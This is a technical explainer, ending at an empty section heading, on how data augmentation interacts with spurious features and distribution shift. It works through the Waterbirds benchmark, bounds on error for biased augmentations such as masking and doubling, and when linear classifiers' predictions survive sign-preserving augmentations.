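# Data augmentation and spurious correlations in supervised learning under distribution shift

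## What are data augmentation, spurious features and distribution shift?

Data augmentation means training a machine learning model on altered copies of its training examples. A developer might mirror a photograph, tilt it or blank out a patch, or swap some words in a sentence. The copy usually keeps the original's label. Developers usually do this to limit overfitting, where a model fits accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Augmentation can also change which features the model relies on, which matters when some of them are misleading.

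Bird photographs are a standard example. Suppose a collection of them is labelled "waterbird" or "landbird". Most of the waterbirds appear over water, because that is where people photograph gulls and ducks, and most of the landbirds appear among trees. A model can score well on this collection by learning to recognize the birds, but it can score nearly as well by learning to recognize water, which may be easier because the background fills much of the frame. The two strategies give different results only on the few photographs where the bird and background don't match. A model that has learned to recognize water will label a gull in a car park as a landbird.

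### Training with and without altered copies

In supervised learning a model f takes an input x and predicts its label y, and a loss function ℓ scores how bad the prediction is. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation, picks the model with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Every example counts equally in the average loss, so using a pattern that holds in 95 out of 100 photographs lowers it a great deal, and the 5 exceptions raise it only a little.

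With augmentation, the developer draws a random alteration g each time training visits an example, so the quantity to minimise becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ E_g[ ℓ(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) ]

where E_g means the average over all the alterations that might come up. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, study this objective for linear models, which predict by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results.

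The formula changes the input but keeps the label yᵢ, and whether this is legitimate depends on the task. He, Xie and colleagues (2019) give the example of digits in *Data Augmentation Revisited*. Inverting the colours of a digit image works well as an augmentation, because colour doesn't indicate which digit it is. Mirroring is routine for natural photographs, but nobody uses it on digits, because their direction matters.

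### Core, spurious and noise features

A core feature is one whose relation to the label holds in both training and deployment, such as the shape of a gull's bill. Some papers call it a "label-relevant", "signal" or "robust" feature. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in deployment, as the water does. A noise feature has no relation to the label in the population, though it may seem to in a small sample.

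All three appear together in a small linear model from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). The label y is either 1 or −1. A second attribute a, which represents the background, is also 1 or −1 and equals y in most training examples. The core feature is a random number centred on y, the spurious feature is a random number centred on a, and the many noise features are random numbers centred on zero.

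The noise features let a model memorise training examples. With enough of them, each example has a nearly unique pattern of noise, and the model can put weight on that pattern to get the example right without changing its other predictions. This is possible when the model is overparameterised, meaning it has more adjustable parameters than training examples. Such a model can reach zero training error in more than one way. If it relies on the spurious feature, it has to memorise only the minority of examples in which a and y disagree, whereas if it relies on the core feature, and that feature is the noisier of the two, it has to memorise a fixed fraction of the whole training set. Memorising takes large weights, and the training procedure in this setting finds the solution with the smallest weights overall. The model therefore uses the spurious feature rather than the core feature when the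 majority is large and the spurious feature is clean.

A feature is spurious only relative to some wider set of conditions. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) make this explicit in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* by imagining an "ideal" distribution in which every combination of label and circumstance is equally common, including cows in deserts and camels in green pastures. The robust features are then the most compact summary of the input that keeps all its information about the label under that distribution. A representation contains spurious features if it carries information that this summary does not determine, such as the background behind the cow.

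*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), which treats a boat as the core feature and the blue background as the spurious one, proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss. Some reliance can improve predictions when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. A developer who looks only at average accuracy on such data therefore has no reason to remove the spurious feature.

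### Deployment shift and augmentation-induced shift

A distribution here is the set of probabilities of seeing different kinds of example. "Distribution shift" means that two distributions differ, and in the literature on augmentation, the phrase refers to two separate things.

Deployment shift is a difference between the original training distribution and the distribution in use, such as when a model trained on photographs of gulls in other places is used on gulls in a car park. Augmentation-induced shift is a difference that the developer creates between the original training data and the augmented data. For example, blanking out a tenth of every training image causes augmentation-induced shift if no image in use has blank patches, even if the world has not changed since the photographs were taken.

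He et al. write P for the original distribution and P_aug for the augmented one. They point out that training lowers the loss under P_aug, but performance depends on the loss under P. The gap between the two distributions can be large. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) measured it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using a statistical distance between the augmented training images and the unaugmented test images. Strong augmentation (random resized crops, colour changes, conversion to grey and mirroring) gave about six times the distance of mild augmentation (padded crops and mirroring).

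A theorem about augmentation-induced shift need not apply to deployment shift. Suppose the rule "water means waterbird" holds for 95% of the birds in the original distribution, P. Its error under P is 5%, so it satisfies any guarantee that requires only an error of 5% or less under P. If each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water, the rule's error would be 50%, and on the birds with the wrong background it is 100%. These higher errors don't contradict the guarantee, because it covers only P.

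Lin and colleagues prove error bounds for augmentations that shift the data. In their setting, the augmentation shifts the training data but not the test data, so the bounds do not seem to cover deployment shift. Their classification results also assume that the core feature is independent of every other feature, which rules out spurious features, because a spurious feature is correlated with the label and therefore with the core feature.

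Increasing one of these shifts can reduce the other. A developer who pastes birds onto random backgrounds deliberately makes the training data less like the original data, hoping to make them more like the data the model will be used on. So a large augmentation-induced shift is not a fault in itself, and its size is not very informative unless we know which features changed.

Covariate shift can cause problems even though only the frequency of inputs changes and the correct label for each input stays the same. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the training distribution covers every input that the ideal distribution does, the best features to learn are the same under both. Real datasets never have such coverage, and the features that best summarise an incomplete training distribution may include spurious ones or leave out robust ones.

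### Mean augmentation, augmentation covariance and bias

Lin and colleagues describe an augmentation by two quantities. The mean augmentation, μ(x), is the average of all the altered copies of one example x. The augmentation covariance is a matrix that describes how much the copies vary around that average and in which directions. For a linear model trained on squared error, the solution depends on the augmentation only through these two quantities and has a closed form.

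An augmentation is unbiased on average if its mean μ(x) equals x, and biased otherwise. Random masking, which sets each feature of x to zero independently with probability β, has both biased and unbiased versions. Plain masking is biased because its mean is (1 − β)x, so it shrinks every feature towards zero on average. For example, if a feature is 10 and β is 0.2, the masked feature is 0 a fifth of the time and 10 otherwise, so its mean is 8.

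Dividing every copy by 1 − β raises the value of the surviving copies to 12.5 and restores the mean to 10, but it also increases the standard deviation of the copies from 4 to 5. The variance of a feature with value x is β(1 − β)x² without rescaling and βx²/(1 − β) with it. Because the masks are independent, the covariance matrix is diagonal.

An unbiased augmentation can still create a large augmentation-induced shift, because it preserves the mean of the data but can change the spread. No single copy of the rescaled feature has the value 10, and a photograph with a fifth of its pixels black does not resemble the original, even if the average over many copies does.

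The word "bias" also has an older meaning in statistics, and the two are easy to confuse. The bias of an estimator is the gap between the true weights and the weights that the fitting procedure would produce on average, if one could repeat it with fresh noise in the labels. Augmentation bias is the gap between μ(x) and x, a fact about the data before any fitting starts. Rescaled masking shows how far apart they are. Its augmentation bias is zero for every β below 1, yet in the bound that Lin and colleagues give for it, the estimator's bias grows as β rises. (Some authors also call spurious correlations "dataset biases", which makes three.)

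### Four measures of error

The usual measure of error for numerical predictions is mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and true values. Lin and colleagues compare predictions with the true value without its random noise. For true weights θ* and fitted weights θ̂, the error is the average of (x·θ̂ − x·θ*)² over new examples x.

For two-class predictions they use the probability of error, which is the share of new examples for which x·θ̂ and x·θ* have opposite signs. This too compares predictions with the noiseless answer, so a perfect model scores zero even if some recorded labels are wrong. Because only the sign counts, halving every prediction doesn't change the probability of error, though it can greatly increase the mean squared error. This is why an augmentation that preserves the sign of the core feature may do less harm in classification than in regression.

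Lin and colleagues compute both measures on new examples from the original distribution, so deployment shift needs a different measure, such as error on unseen domains. A domain is a source of data with its own characteristics, such as a hospital or a camera, and the measure is the error rate on examples from a domain not used in training. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe pneumonia classifiers that relied on the metal tokens different hospitals leave in their chest X-rays. Relying on those tokens would have improved the classifiers' scores on scans from the same hospitals. The error rate on unseen domains depends heavily on which domain one holds out, and a model can do well on one new hospital and badly on another.

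Worst-group accuracy is more specific. It divides the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and reports the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = 1 − max over groups g of (error rate in g)

Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The rule "water means waterbird" has a worst-group accuracy of zero, whatever its average accuracy. To measure worst-group accuracy, someone must know the spurious feature and record it for the test examples. The measure can miss a model's dependence on other features that nobody thought to record.

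### The Waterbirds benchmark

Waterbirds is a test based on the bird example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs from one existing collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The water scenes show ocean or lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, the smallest group. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

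The team started with a ResNet50, an image network that already had general training, and trained it further on Waterbirds by minimising average loss, without data augmentation. It classified every training image correctly, but on the test set its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average can stay this high because it weights the four groups by their share of the training set. Perfect accuracy on the 56 rare training images evidently did not carry over to new images of the same kind, which fits the account of memorisation. A later experiment, by Sagawa and colleagues in 2020, also fits that account. They trained simpler classifiers of different sizes on Waterbirds, giving the rare groups extra weight. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a small model that could not fit all its training data. Models large enough to fit all the data had worst-group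 errors of at least 42.4%.

Changing the training loss can also reduce reliance on spurious features. In a tuned comparison, also without augmentation, the 2019 team raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% by minimising the worst group's loss instead of the average loss and using stronger regularisation. This method needs a background label for every training image.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) shows how much the background alone can affect a model's predictions. It tested a trained Waterbirds model on 1,000 test images with the regions the model normally uses covered. Accuracy was 90.6% and 97.3% in two of the groups and 30.3% and 34.5% in the other two, about what one would expect if the model was relying on the background.

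*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists Waterbirds among four widely used benchmarks, but the benchmark is no longer very hard. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90%, which its authors believe is a record, with models that had learned from images and text together, even when every training bird matched its background. Waterbirds is still useful as a controlled experiment because its makers know exactly which feature is spurious and how strongly that feature tracks the label.

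It is less certain that a result on Waterbirds carries over to other data. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) scored benchmarks on how well their rankings of methods agree with those from other benchmarks where the spurious correlation causes similar difficulty. Waterbirds had the highest score, but it tied with Citybirds, a near copy that Bell and colleagues made by swapping in urban and rural scenes. The method that did best on Waterbirds in published results was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. By Bell and colleagues' measure, a spurious correlation is not the main difficulty in NICO++, so the disagreement may not count against Waterbirds as a test of spurious correlations. It is still a reason not to choose a method for a new dataset based on its Waterbirds score.

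## What does biased augmentation do to numerical predictions?

For an augmentation that is unbiased on average, training a linear model on altered copies with squared error amounts to a form of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Lin and colleagues show this by splitting each altered copy into its mean and its random variation around that mean. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves the objective

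‖μ(X)θ − y‖² + n θᵀCov(X)θ

Here X is the matrix of the n training inputs, y is the vector of their labels, and Cov(X) is the augmentation covariance averaged over the training set. If the augmentation is unbiased, μ(X) equals X, so the first term is the ordinary least-squares loss on the original data and the second term is the penalty.

A biased augmentation changes the first term by moving each original input x to μ(x). The labels don't change, and in this model each label is x·θ* plus noise. Training therefore fits weights that predict each label from the displaced input, but the developer then applies those weights to new inputs that haven't been displaced. Training is no longer exactly equivalent to ridge regression on the original data.

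The ridge regression formulas for bias and variance in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) have the same asymmetry, because augmentation replaces the covariance of the training inputs but not that of the test inputs.

### The error bound for biased augmentation

Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error in their Theorem 2:

MSE ≲ R₁² · (√MSE° + R₂)²

MSE° is the bound from their Theorem 1 for unbiased augmentations. The symbol ≲ hides a constant factor that does not depend on the number of examples or features. The theorem holds with high probability, assuming that the mean augmentation has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and that the augmentation covariance in the sample is close to its expected value.

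R₁ measures covariate shift, the difference between the inputs the model trained on and the inputs it meets in the test:

R₁ = 1 + ‖Σ^(1/2) Σ̄^(−1/2) − I‖

Σ is the covariance of the original inputs, Σ̄ is the covariance of the mean augmentations μ(x), and I is the identity matrix. The norm measures the difference between the two covariances in the direction where they differ most, so one badly distorted feature can determine R₁ for the whole model. If an augmentation flips the sign of one feature half the time, that feature's mean over augmentations is zero for every input. Σ̄ then has no inverse and R₁ has no finite value, even if the feature has no effect on the true answer.

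R₂ measures the mismatch between inputs and labels. Write ξ(x) = μ(x) − x for the displacement of one example. Then

R₂ = √‖Σ̄C⁻¹‖ · (1 + Δ_G/(1 − c)) · (√Δ_ξ ‖θ*‖ + ‖θ*‖_ξ) · S

C is the expected augmentation covariance. Δ_G and Δ_ξ are sampling errors, which shrink as the training set grows. The constant c is below 1 and caps Δ_G. S depends on the eigenvalues of the covariance after augmentation has transformed it.

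The most informative term is ‖θ*‖_ξ, the root mean square of ξ(x)·θ*. It measures how much displacing the input typically changes the true value. If an augmentation displaces only features whose true weight is zero, this term is zero, though R₁ can still exceed 1.

Lin and colleagues call this second effect "label shift". In Theorem 2, each label is attached to an input other than the one that produced it, while the frequency of the labels stays the same. The term usually means that some labels are more common in deployment than in training, for example if waterbirds make up half the photographs in use and a quarter of the training set.

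When the augmentation is unbiased, the bound reduces to MSE° with no added error from bias, as expected. In this case μ(x) = x for every x, so Σ̄ = Σ and R₁ = 1. The displacement ξ is zero, so both terms in the third factor of R₂ are zero and R₂ = 0.

### Doubling every input

The simplest biased augmentation is g(x) = 2x, which Lin and colleagues use to contrast regression with classification. Every augmented copy of x is the same, so the augmentation covariance is zero. Theorem 2 doesn't apply directly, because R₂ contains the inverse of that covariance, but the error is easy to work out without the theorem.

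Least squares on doubled inputs gives exactly half the weights it would on the originals, so a model that would have predicted 300 on an ordinary test input now predicts 150. With unlimited data, the original fit would recover θ* and the augmented fit gives θ*/2, so the augmented fit's mean squared error is the average of (x·θ*/2)². When the features are centred on zero, this is a quarter of the signal variance, which is the average of (x·θ*)². More data can't reduce this error, because the weights are already the best ones for the doubled inputs.

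Multiplying the inputs by another number k gives an error of (1 − 1/k)² times the signal variance. Shrinking is worse than stretching by the same factor. If the developer halves the inputs, the weights double and the error equals the signal variance, the same error as a model that always predicts zero.

### Masking without rescaling

Plain random masking with probability β has the mean (1 − β)x. The covariance of the mean augmentations is Σ̄ = (1 − β)²Σ, which makes Σ^(1/2)Σ̄^(−1/2) equal to the identity divided by 1 − β. Hence

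R₁ = 1 + β/(1 − β) = 1/(1 − β)

The displacement is ξ(x) = −βx, so the mismatch term ‖θ*‖_ξ is β times the signal's standard deviation. The bound multiplies the square of this term by R₁², which is 1.56 at β = 0.2 and 4 at β = 0.5.

For regression, Lin and colleagues recommend removing the bias from the augmentation. For masking, this means dividing every copy by 1 − β, which brings R₁ back to 1 and R₂ to 0. They compare their bound for the rescaled mask (Corollary 1 in the preprint) with their bound for the plain mask (Corollary 7) and conclude that the plain mask has an additional penalty from distribution shift. With the rescaled mask, the estimator's bias still grows with β, but in Corollary 1 its variance falls as β grows.

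### Does rescaling always reduce the error?

Comparing two upper bounds does not settle which method has the smaller error, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether Theorem 2 is tight. For masking, algebra gives a more definite answer, because a weight vector θ makes the same prediction on a rescaled copy as θ/(1 − β) makes on the plain copy. So if the developer adds no other penalty, rescaling the copies only shrinks the weights: the best weights under rescaled masking are exactly 1 − β times the best weights under plain masking, whatever the data.

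This shrinkage always reduces the part of the error that comes from noise in the labels. The variance under plain masking is R₁² = 1/(1 − β)² times the variance under rescaled masking. The systematic part of the error can increase or decrease, depending on how much the features overlap. The table gives this part, as a share of the signal variance, for two simple cases with unlimited data. The features are uncorrelated in the first case, and in the second the model has ten identical copies of a single feature that determines the true value.

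| Features | Masking rate β | Error, plain mask | Error, rescaled mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.2 | 0% | 4% |
| Uncorrelated | 0.5 | 0% | 25% |
| Ten identical copies | 0.2 | 4.8% | 0.06% |
| Ten identical copies | 0.5 | 67% | 0.8% |

When features are uncorrelated, plain masking recovers the true weights. A masked feature contributes zero to the prediction whatever its weight, and the other features can't compensate for its absence, so the model learns each weight only from the copies in which that feature is unmasked. Plain masking leaves the feature at its correct value in those copies, while rescaled masking inflates it. At β = 0.5, rescaling doubles the unmasked values, which halves the learned weights.

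Identical features behave differently because they can replace one another. At β = 0.5, about five of the ten copies remain in a typical training example, and the weights grow large enough for five to carry the whole signal. In the test, all ten are present, and the plain-mask model's predictions are 82% too large, while the rescaled model's are 9% too small.

The bound in Theorem 2 is not tight in general. In the uncorrelated case with the plain mask, it is at least (β/(1 − β))² times the signal variance, however much data there is. At β = 0.5 this is the whole signal variance, while the actual error goes to zero. A large R₁ or R₂ therefore means that damage is possible, but doesn't measure how large it is.

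Rescaling still seems a sensible default when the labels are noisy or the features are highly redundant, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph often are. But the plain and rescaled models differ only by one multiplier, so a developer could also choose the multiplier that gives the lowest error on unaugmented validation data.

### Splitting the augmented risk into two parts

Theorem 2 starts from the error that an unbiased augmentation would give and adds the cost of bias. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk*, start from the expected loss on augmented data and ask how it differs from the expected loss on the originals. They work with classifiers trained on cross-entropy, the loss that equals −ln q(y|x) when the model gives the correct label y a probability of q(y|x). If x′ is an altered copy of x, their result is

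augmented risk = original risk + E[ln q(y|x) − ln q(y|x′)]

The last term is the gap, which is positive if the model tends to give the correct label a higher probability on the originals than on the copies. The result follows from adding and subtracting the loss on the original. The only assumption is that the alteration does not depend on the label given the original.

Yang and colleagues prove this for cross-entropy, but the same subtraction works for squared error, where the gap is the average of (x′·θ − y)² − (x·θ − y)². For an unbiased augmentation of a linear model, this equals θᵀCθ, which is the ridge penalty again. For a biased augmentation, it can be negative. In the doubling example with unlimited data, the trained model's augmented risk comes only from label noise, while its original risk is higher by a quarter of the signal variance, so the gap is minus that amount. A negative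 gap means the model does better on the copies than on the originals, which doesn't fit Yang and colleagues' description of the gap as a "consistency regularization term", one that rewards a model for treating a copy like its original.

Their concern is with the early stages of training. They argue that augmentation then causes large changes in many of the features the network computes, including the ones that best indicate the class. The easiest way to reduce the gap is to make the weights on those features similar for every class, which stops the model from using them. The original risk pushes these weights apart. Their correction is to multiply the gap by a coefficient λ below 1. (Their pseudocode gives the gap the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that would reward the model for misclassifying the copies.)

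Rearranging the terms makes the correction look more familiar:

corrected loss = (1 − λ) · loss on the original + λ · loss on the copy

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary augmentation, λ = 0 gives no augmentation, and λ = 0.5 weights originals and copies equally. In the doubling example with squared error, λ = 0.5 raises the learned weights from 0.5θ* to 0.6θ* and lowers the error from 25% to 16% of the signal variance, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

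The experiments are all on image classification, so they are only indirect evidence about numerical prediction. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-18 network had an error rate of 21.2% with ordinary augmentation and 20.2% with λ = 0.5, the best of the ten values tried. At λ = 0.0001 the error was 35.1%, so removing nearly all of the augmentation was much worse than leaving the gap at full strength. Yang and colleagues compared the λ values on the test set, so the one-point gain for the best value is slightly optimistic.

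The later experiments used λ = 0.5. On Food-101, a collection of food photographs, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 78.3% with ResNet-18 and from 82.6% to 83.5% with the larger ResNet-50. The method processes twice as many images per training step, but doubling the ordinary method's batch size did not eliminate the difference in accuracy.

The gain was larger under deployment shift. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The team trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth, and average accuracy with ResNet-18 rose from 76.6% to 79.9%. For both methods, however, they kept the version of the model that scored best on the test style, which a developer without labelled data from the new domain could not do.

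## When do class predictions survive biased augmentation?

A linear classifier's predicted class depends only on the sign of its output, so doubling every training input doesn't change the predicted classes. For the same reason, masking with rescaling gives the same predicted classes as masking without it.

Doubling and masking rescale every feature by the same factor on average. An augmentation that affects features differently can change the direction of the weight vector as well as its length, so some predicted classes may change. Lin and colleagues give conditions under which the classification error still satisfies the kind of bound they prove for unbiased augmentations.

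### A model with one core feature

The classification model comes from Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*. Each input has p features, and the sign of one of them, the core feature x_t, determines the class:

y = sgn(x_t) with probability 1 − ν, and y = −sgn(x_t) with probability ν

Here ν is the share of wrong labels, which must be below 1/2. The other features are all noise features.

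Training minimises squared error on the labels 1 and −1, as if the class were a number. Lin and colleagues chose this loss mainly because it gives a formula for the weights, and they cite earlier work in which it did about as well as cross-entropy in classification. The probability of error is the probability that the sign of a prediction differs from sgn(x_t).

### Survival and contamination

Two numbers summarise the learned weights θ̂. Survival is the weight on the core feature, and contamination is the combined weight on all the others, with each weight scaled by the size of its feature:

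SU = √λ_t · θ̂_t

CN = √( Σ_{j≠t} λ_j θ̂_j² )

λ_j is the variance of feature j in the original data. The scaling is necessary because a small weight on a feature that varies a lot can affect predictions more than a large weight on one that hardly varies. Survival can be negative, if the model has learned the core feature backwards. Contamination can't.

When the features are independent and Gaussian, Muthukumar and colleagues showed that these two numbers determine the error exactly:

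probability of error = 1/2 − arctan(SU/CN)/π

The formula has a geometric explanation. Let u be the core feature divided by its standard deviation, and let v be the combined contribution of the noise features, scaled the same way. The prediction is then SU·u + CN·v, where u and v are independent standard Gaussians, so the point (u, v) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. One line through the origin separates the true classes and another separates the predicted classes. The model is wrong in the two opposite wedges between these lines. If survival is positive, each wedge has an angle of arctan(CN/SU), so the probability of error is arctan(CN/SU)/π.

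The error is 6.3% when the ratio SU/CN is 5, 14.8% when it is 2, and 50%, the same as chance, when it is 0. At a ratio of −2 the error is 85.2%, so a model with the core feature backwards does worse than chance. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged, so doubling the inputs does not raise the error.

Wrong labels reduce survival. With unlimited data and a Gaussian core feature, survival is about 0.80 · (1 − 2ν), where ν is the fraction of wrong labels, or 0.64 if a tenth of the labels are wrong. Contamination is zero in that case because the noise features are unrelated to the label. In a finite sample, they correlate with the label by chance, so the model gives them some weight.

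### The bound for unbiased augmentations

Theorem 3 of Lin and colleagues bounds the error after training with an unbiased augmentation. (This theorem and the next, Theorem 4, are numbered 9 and 11 in the version that Lin and colleagues published in a journal in 2024.) It depends on how strongly the augmentation disturbs each feature relative to the feature's own variation. If the alterations to different features are uncorrelated, this is the ratio

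λ_j^aug = (variance of the mean augmentation of feature j) / (average variance of its altered copies around their mean)

A large λ_j^aug means that the alterations barely obscure the feature. In general, these numbers are the eigenvalues of a matrix, Σ_aug, which combines the covariance of the mean augmentations with the expected augmentation covariance. The theorem assumes the following:

- One feature determines the class, with label noise ν below 1/2.
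- The features are uncorrelated and, after scaling, have a bounded density and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- The core feature is independent of all the other features, and the augmentation alters it independently of them.
- The core feature is among the first n when the features are in decreasing order of λ^aug, where n is the number of training examples. Its position is t.
- For some cut-off k between t and n, three matrices built from the features beyond k are well conditioned: with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest eigenvalue of each is at most L times the smallest.
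- The learned weights are close to those the model would have learned from the expected augmentation covariance instead of the one in the sample. The distance between the two is at most of the order of SU and of CN.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−√n) − 5/n,

probability of error ≲ (CN/SU) · (1 + σ_z √log(SU/CN))

where σ_z measures how heavy the tails of the features are. For Gaussian features there are bounds on both sides. For some constant c of at least 1, the error lies between 1/2 − arctan(c·SU/CN)/π and 1/2 − arctan(SU/(c·CN))/π. The proof in the appendix also requires Σ_aug to be diagonal for this, a condition missing from the statement in the main text.

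The theorem also bounds survival and contamination themselves. Write T for 1 + (1/n) Σ_{j>k} λ_j^aug. If L is a moderate constant and k is well below n, survival is roughly

SU ≈ (1 − 2ν) · λ_t^aug / (T + λ_t^aug)

up to constant factors. Survival is therefore high when the augmentation leaves the core feature clear and when the features beyond the cut-off don't add up to much. The bound on contamination is

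CN ≲ L √( (1 + SU²) · (k/n + n/R) · log n )

R is an effective count of the remaining noise features. It grows when the variation is spread evenly across many of them or when the augmentation disturbs them strongly. Since k is at least t, the term k/n is small only if the core feature ranks well within the first n.

Classification can succeed under random masking strong enough to make regression fail. With rescaled masking, λ^aug is (1 − β)/β for every feature. As β approaches 1, the penalty on the weights grows without limit and shrinks them all towards zero. In regression, the mean squared error then approaches that of a model that always predicts zero. In classification, survival and contamination shrink together, so their ratio need not fall to zero. Lin and colleagues prove that in this limit the classification error goes to zero as the data grow, provided that n is much larger than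 p log n.

For 100 independent features of equal variance, one of them core, and 10,000 training examples with a tenth of the labels wrong, the Gaussian formula gives a ratio of survival to contamination of about 8.3 and an error of 3.8% without masking. With β close to 1, the ratio is about 6.4 and the error is 4.9%. So masking that ruins numerical predictions raises the classification error by only about one percentage point here.

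Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs has the same property. Lin and colleagues consider a case where each feature's variance is a fixed fraction of the previous feature's. As the added noise grows without limit, so does the distance between the original and augmented distributions, and the mean squared error approaches that of always predicting zero. Even then, the classification error approaches zero with enough data.

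Their simulations support this. They trained linear models with twice as many features as examples and a tenth of the labels wrong, using noise injection, random masking and random rotation at various strengths. In regression, noise injection needed careful tuning, while in classification the error was fairly stable for all three. However, the simulations don't test sign preservation, because none of these augmentations reverses the average sign of a feature at the strengths used.

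### The bound for biased augmentations

Theorem 4 extends the result to augmentations whose mean μ(x) differs from x. It keeps the one-feature model and requires the assumptions of Theorem 3 to hold for the mean-augmented data, μ(X), in place of X. The mean augmentations must also be centred on zero and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Two further conditions concern the core feature:

- The mean augmentation changes the core feature independently of the other features.
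- The mean augmentation preserves its sign: sgn(μ(x)_t) = sgn(x_t) for every x.

The probability of error is then at most any bound from Theorem 3, with μ(X) in place of X and the covariance of the mean augmentations, Σ̄, in place of Σ. (The main text states this with ≤ and the appendix with ≲, so it is safer to allow for a constant factor.)

The sign condition applies to the average over each example's augmented copies, so individual copies may have the wrong sign. Suppose a core feature has the value 3, and the augmentation changes it to −1 in a quarter of the copies and leaves it unchanged in the rest. The mean is 2, which is positive, so the example satisfies the condition even though a quarter of its copies have the wrong sign. Lin and colleagues contrast this with the much stricter requirement that every copy keep the sign.

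The proof uses the fact that training with a biased augmentation gives nearly the same weights as training on the inputs μ(x₁), …, μ(x_n) with an unbiased augmentation. The only difference is that the labels come from the signs of the original core features rather than the displaced ones. If the displacement never changes a sign, the two sets of labels are identical, and Theorem 3 applies to the displaced data. The argument fails for regression because the label there depends on the size of the feature as well as its sign.

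The proof appears to skip a step, though. Theorem 3, applied to the displaced data, defines survival and contamination using the variances in Σ̄, but the test uses original inputs, whose variances are in Σ. The difference can be large if the augmentation shrinks the noise features. Suppose two features have variance 1, and an unbiased augmentation gives a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0.2 on the noise feature. The ratio is 5 and the error is 6.3%. If every altered copy of the noise feature is then divided by 10, the core feature and its sign are unchanged, but the least-squares weight on the noise feature rises to 2. On the displaced data, contamination is still 0.2 and the ratio is still 5, so the bound does not change. On original inputs, contamination is 2, the ratio is 0.5 and the error is 35.2%.

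A correction is available when the features remain uncorrelated. Let s_j be the standard deviation of feature j in the mean-augmented data divided by its standard deviation in the original data. The ratio of survival to contamination on original inputs is then at least

(smallest s_j among the noise features) / s_t

times the ratio on the displaced data. In the example this factor is 0.1, which turns 5 into 0.5. For doubling and uniform masking, all the s_j are equal and the factor is 1, so Theorem 4 needs no correction. The factor plays much the same role as the covariate-shift term R₁ in the regression bound.

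Even where no correction is needed, a preserved sign doesn't ensure a low error. Lin and colleagues analyse an augmentation that averages each Gaussian input with a fresh random draw x′ from the same distribution:

g(x) = (x + x′)/√2

The copies have the same distribution as the originals, so the overall input distribution has not shifted. The augmentation is still biased, because the mean copy of x is x/√2, and it preserves the sign of every feature. Survival is of the order of (1 − 2ν) · n/(2n + p), and contamination is at least of the order of √(np)/(n + p). When features far outnumber examples, the ratio of survival to contamination is at most of the order of √(n/p), and the error approaches 50%. A core feature with a very large variance would not help, because the augmentation disturbs each feature in proportion to its variance.

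### Reflecting the core feature

The simplest augmentation that can violate the sign condition is one that reverses the core feature, replacing x_t with −x_t, with probability q. Mirroring photographs does this when the task is to tell whether an arrow points left or right and the copy keeps the original label. The mean is

μ(x)_t = (1 − q)x_t − q·x_t = (1 − 2q)x_t

The mean has the original sign if q is below 1/2. It is zero at q = 1/2, the usual setting for random mirroring, and it has the opposite sign for larger q.

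With unlimited data, least squares gives an independent core feature a weight equal to the average of feature times label, divided by the average of the feature squared. Reflection multiplies the numerator by 1 − 2q and leaves the denominator unchanged, because squaring removes the sign. Survival is therefore also multiplied by 1 − 2q, so it shrinks well before the sign condition fails.

The table starts from a ratio of 5 and holds contamination fixed. In practice, contamination would rise somewhat as q approaches 1/2, because the core feature would explain less of the labels and the noise features would fit more of the remainder by chance.

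| Probability of reflection, q | Mean of the copies | SU/CN | Error | Sign preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x_t | 5 | 6.3% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.8x_t | 4 | 7.8% | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.5x_t | 2.5 | 12.1% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.2x_t | 1 | 25.0% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | No |
| 0.6 | −0.2x_t | −1 | 75.0% | No |

At q = 0.4 the augmentation satisfies the sign condition, but the error is four times what it was without reflection. This is consistent with Theorem 4, because its bound also gets worse as q rises. For the core feature, λ_t^aug is (1 − 2q)²/(4q(1 − q)), which falls from 1.78 at q = 0.1 to 0.04 at q = 0.4. If the augmentation disturbs the other features less, the core feature also drops in the ranking. When there are more features than examples, it may fall out of the first n, and Theorem 3 then gives no bound.

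More data can make up for lost survival as long as q is below 1/2. Contamination goes to zero as the sample grows, so the ratio rises without limit and the error goes to zero, even at q = 0.49. When q is above 1/2, more data pushes the error toward 100%.

### When the sign condition fails

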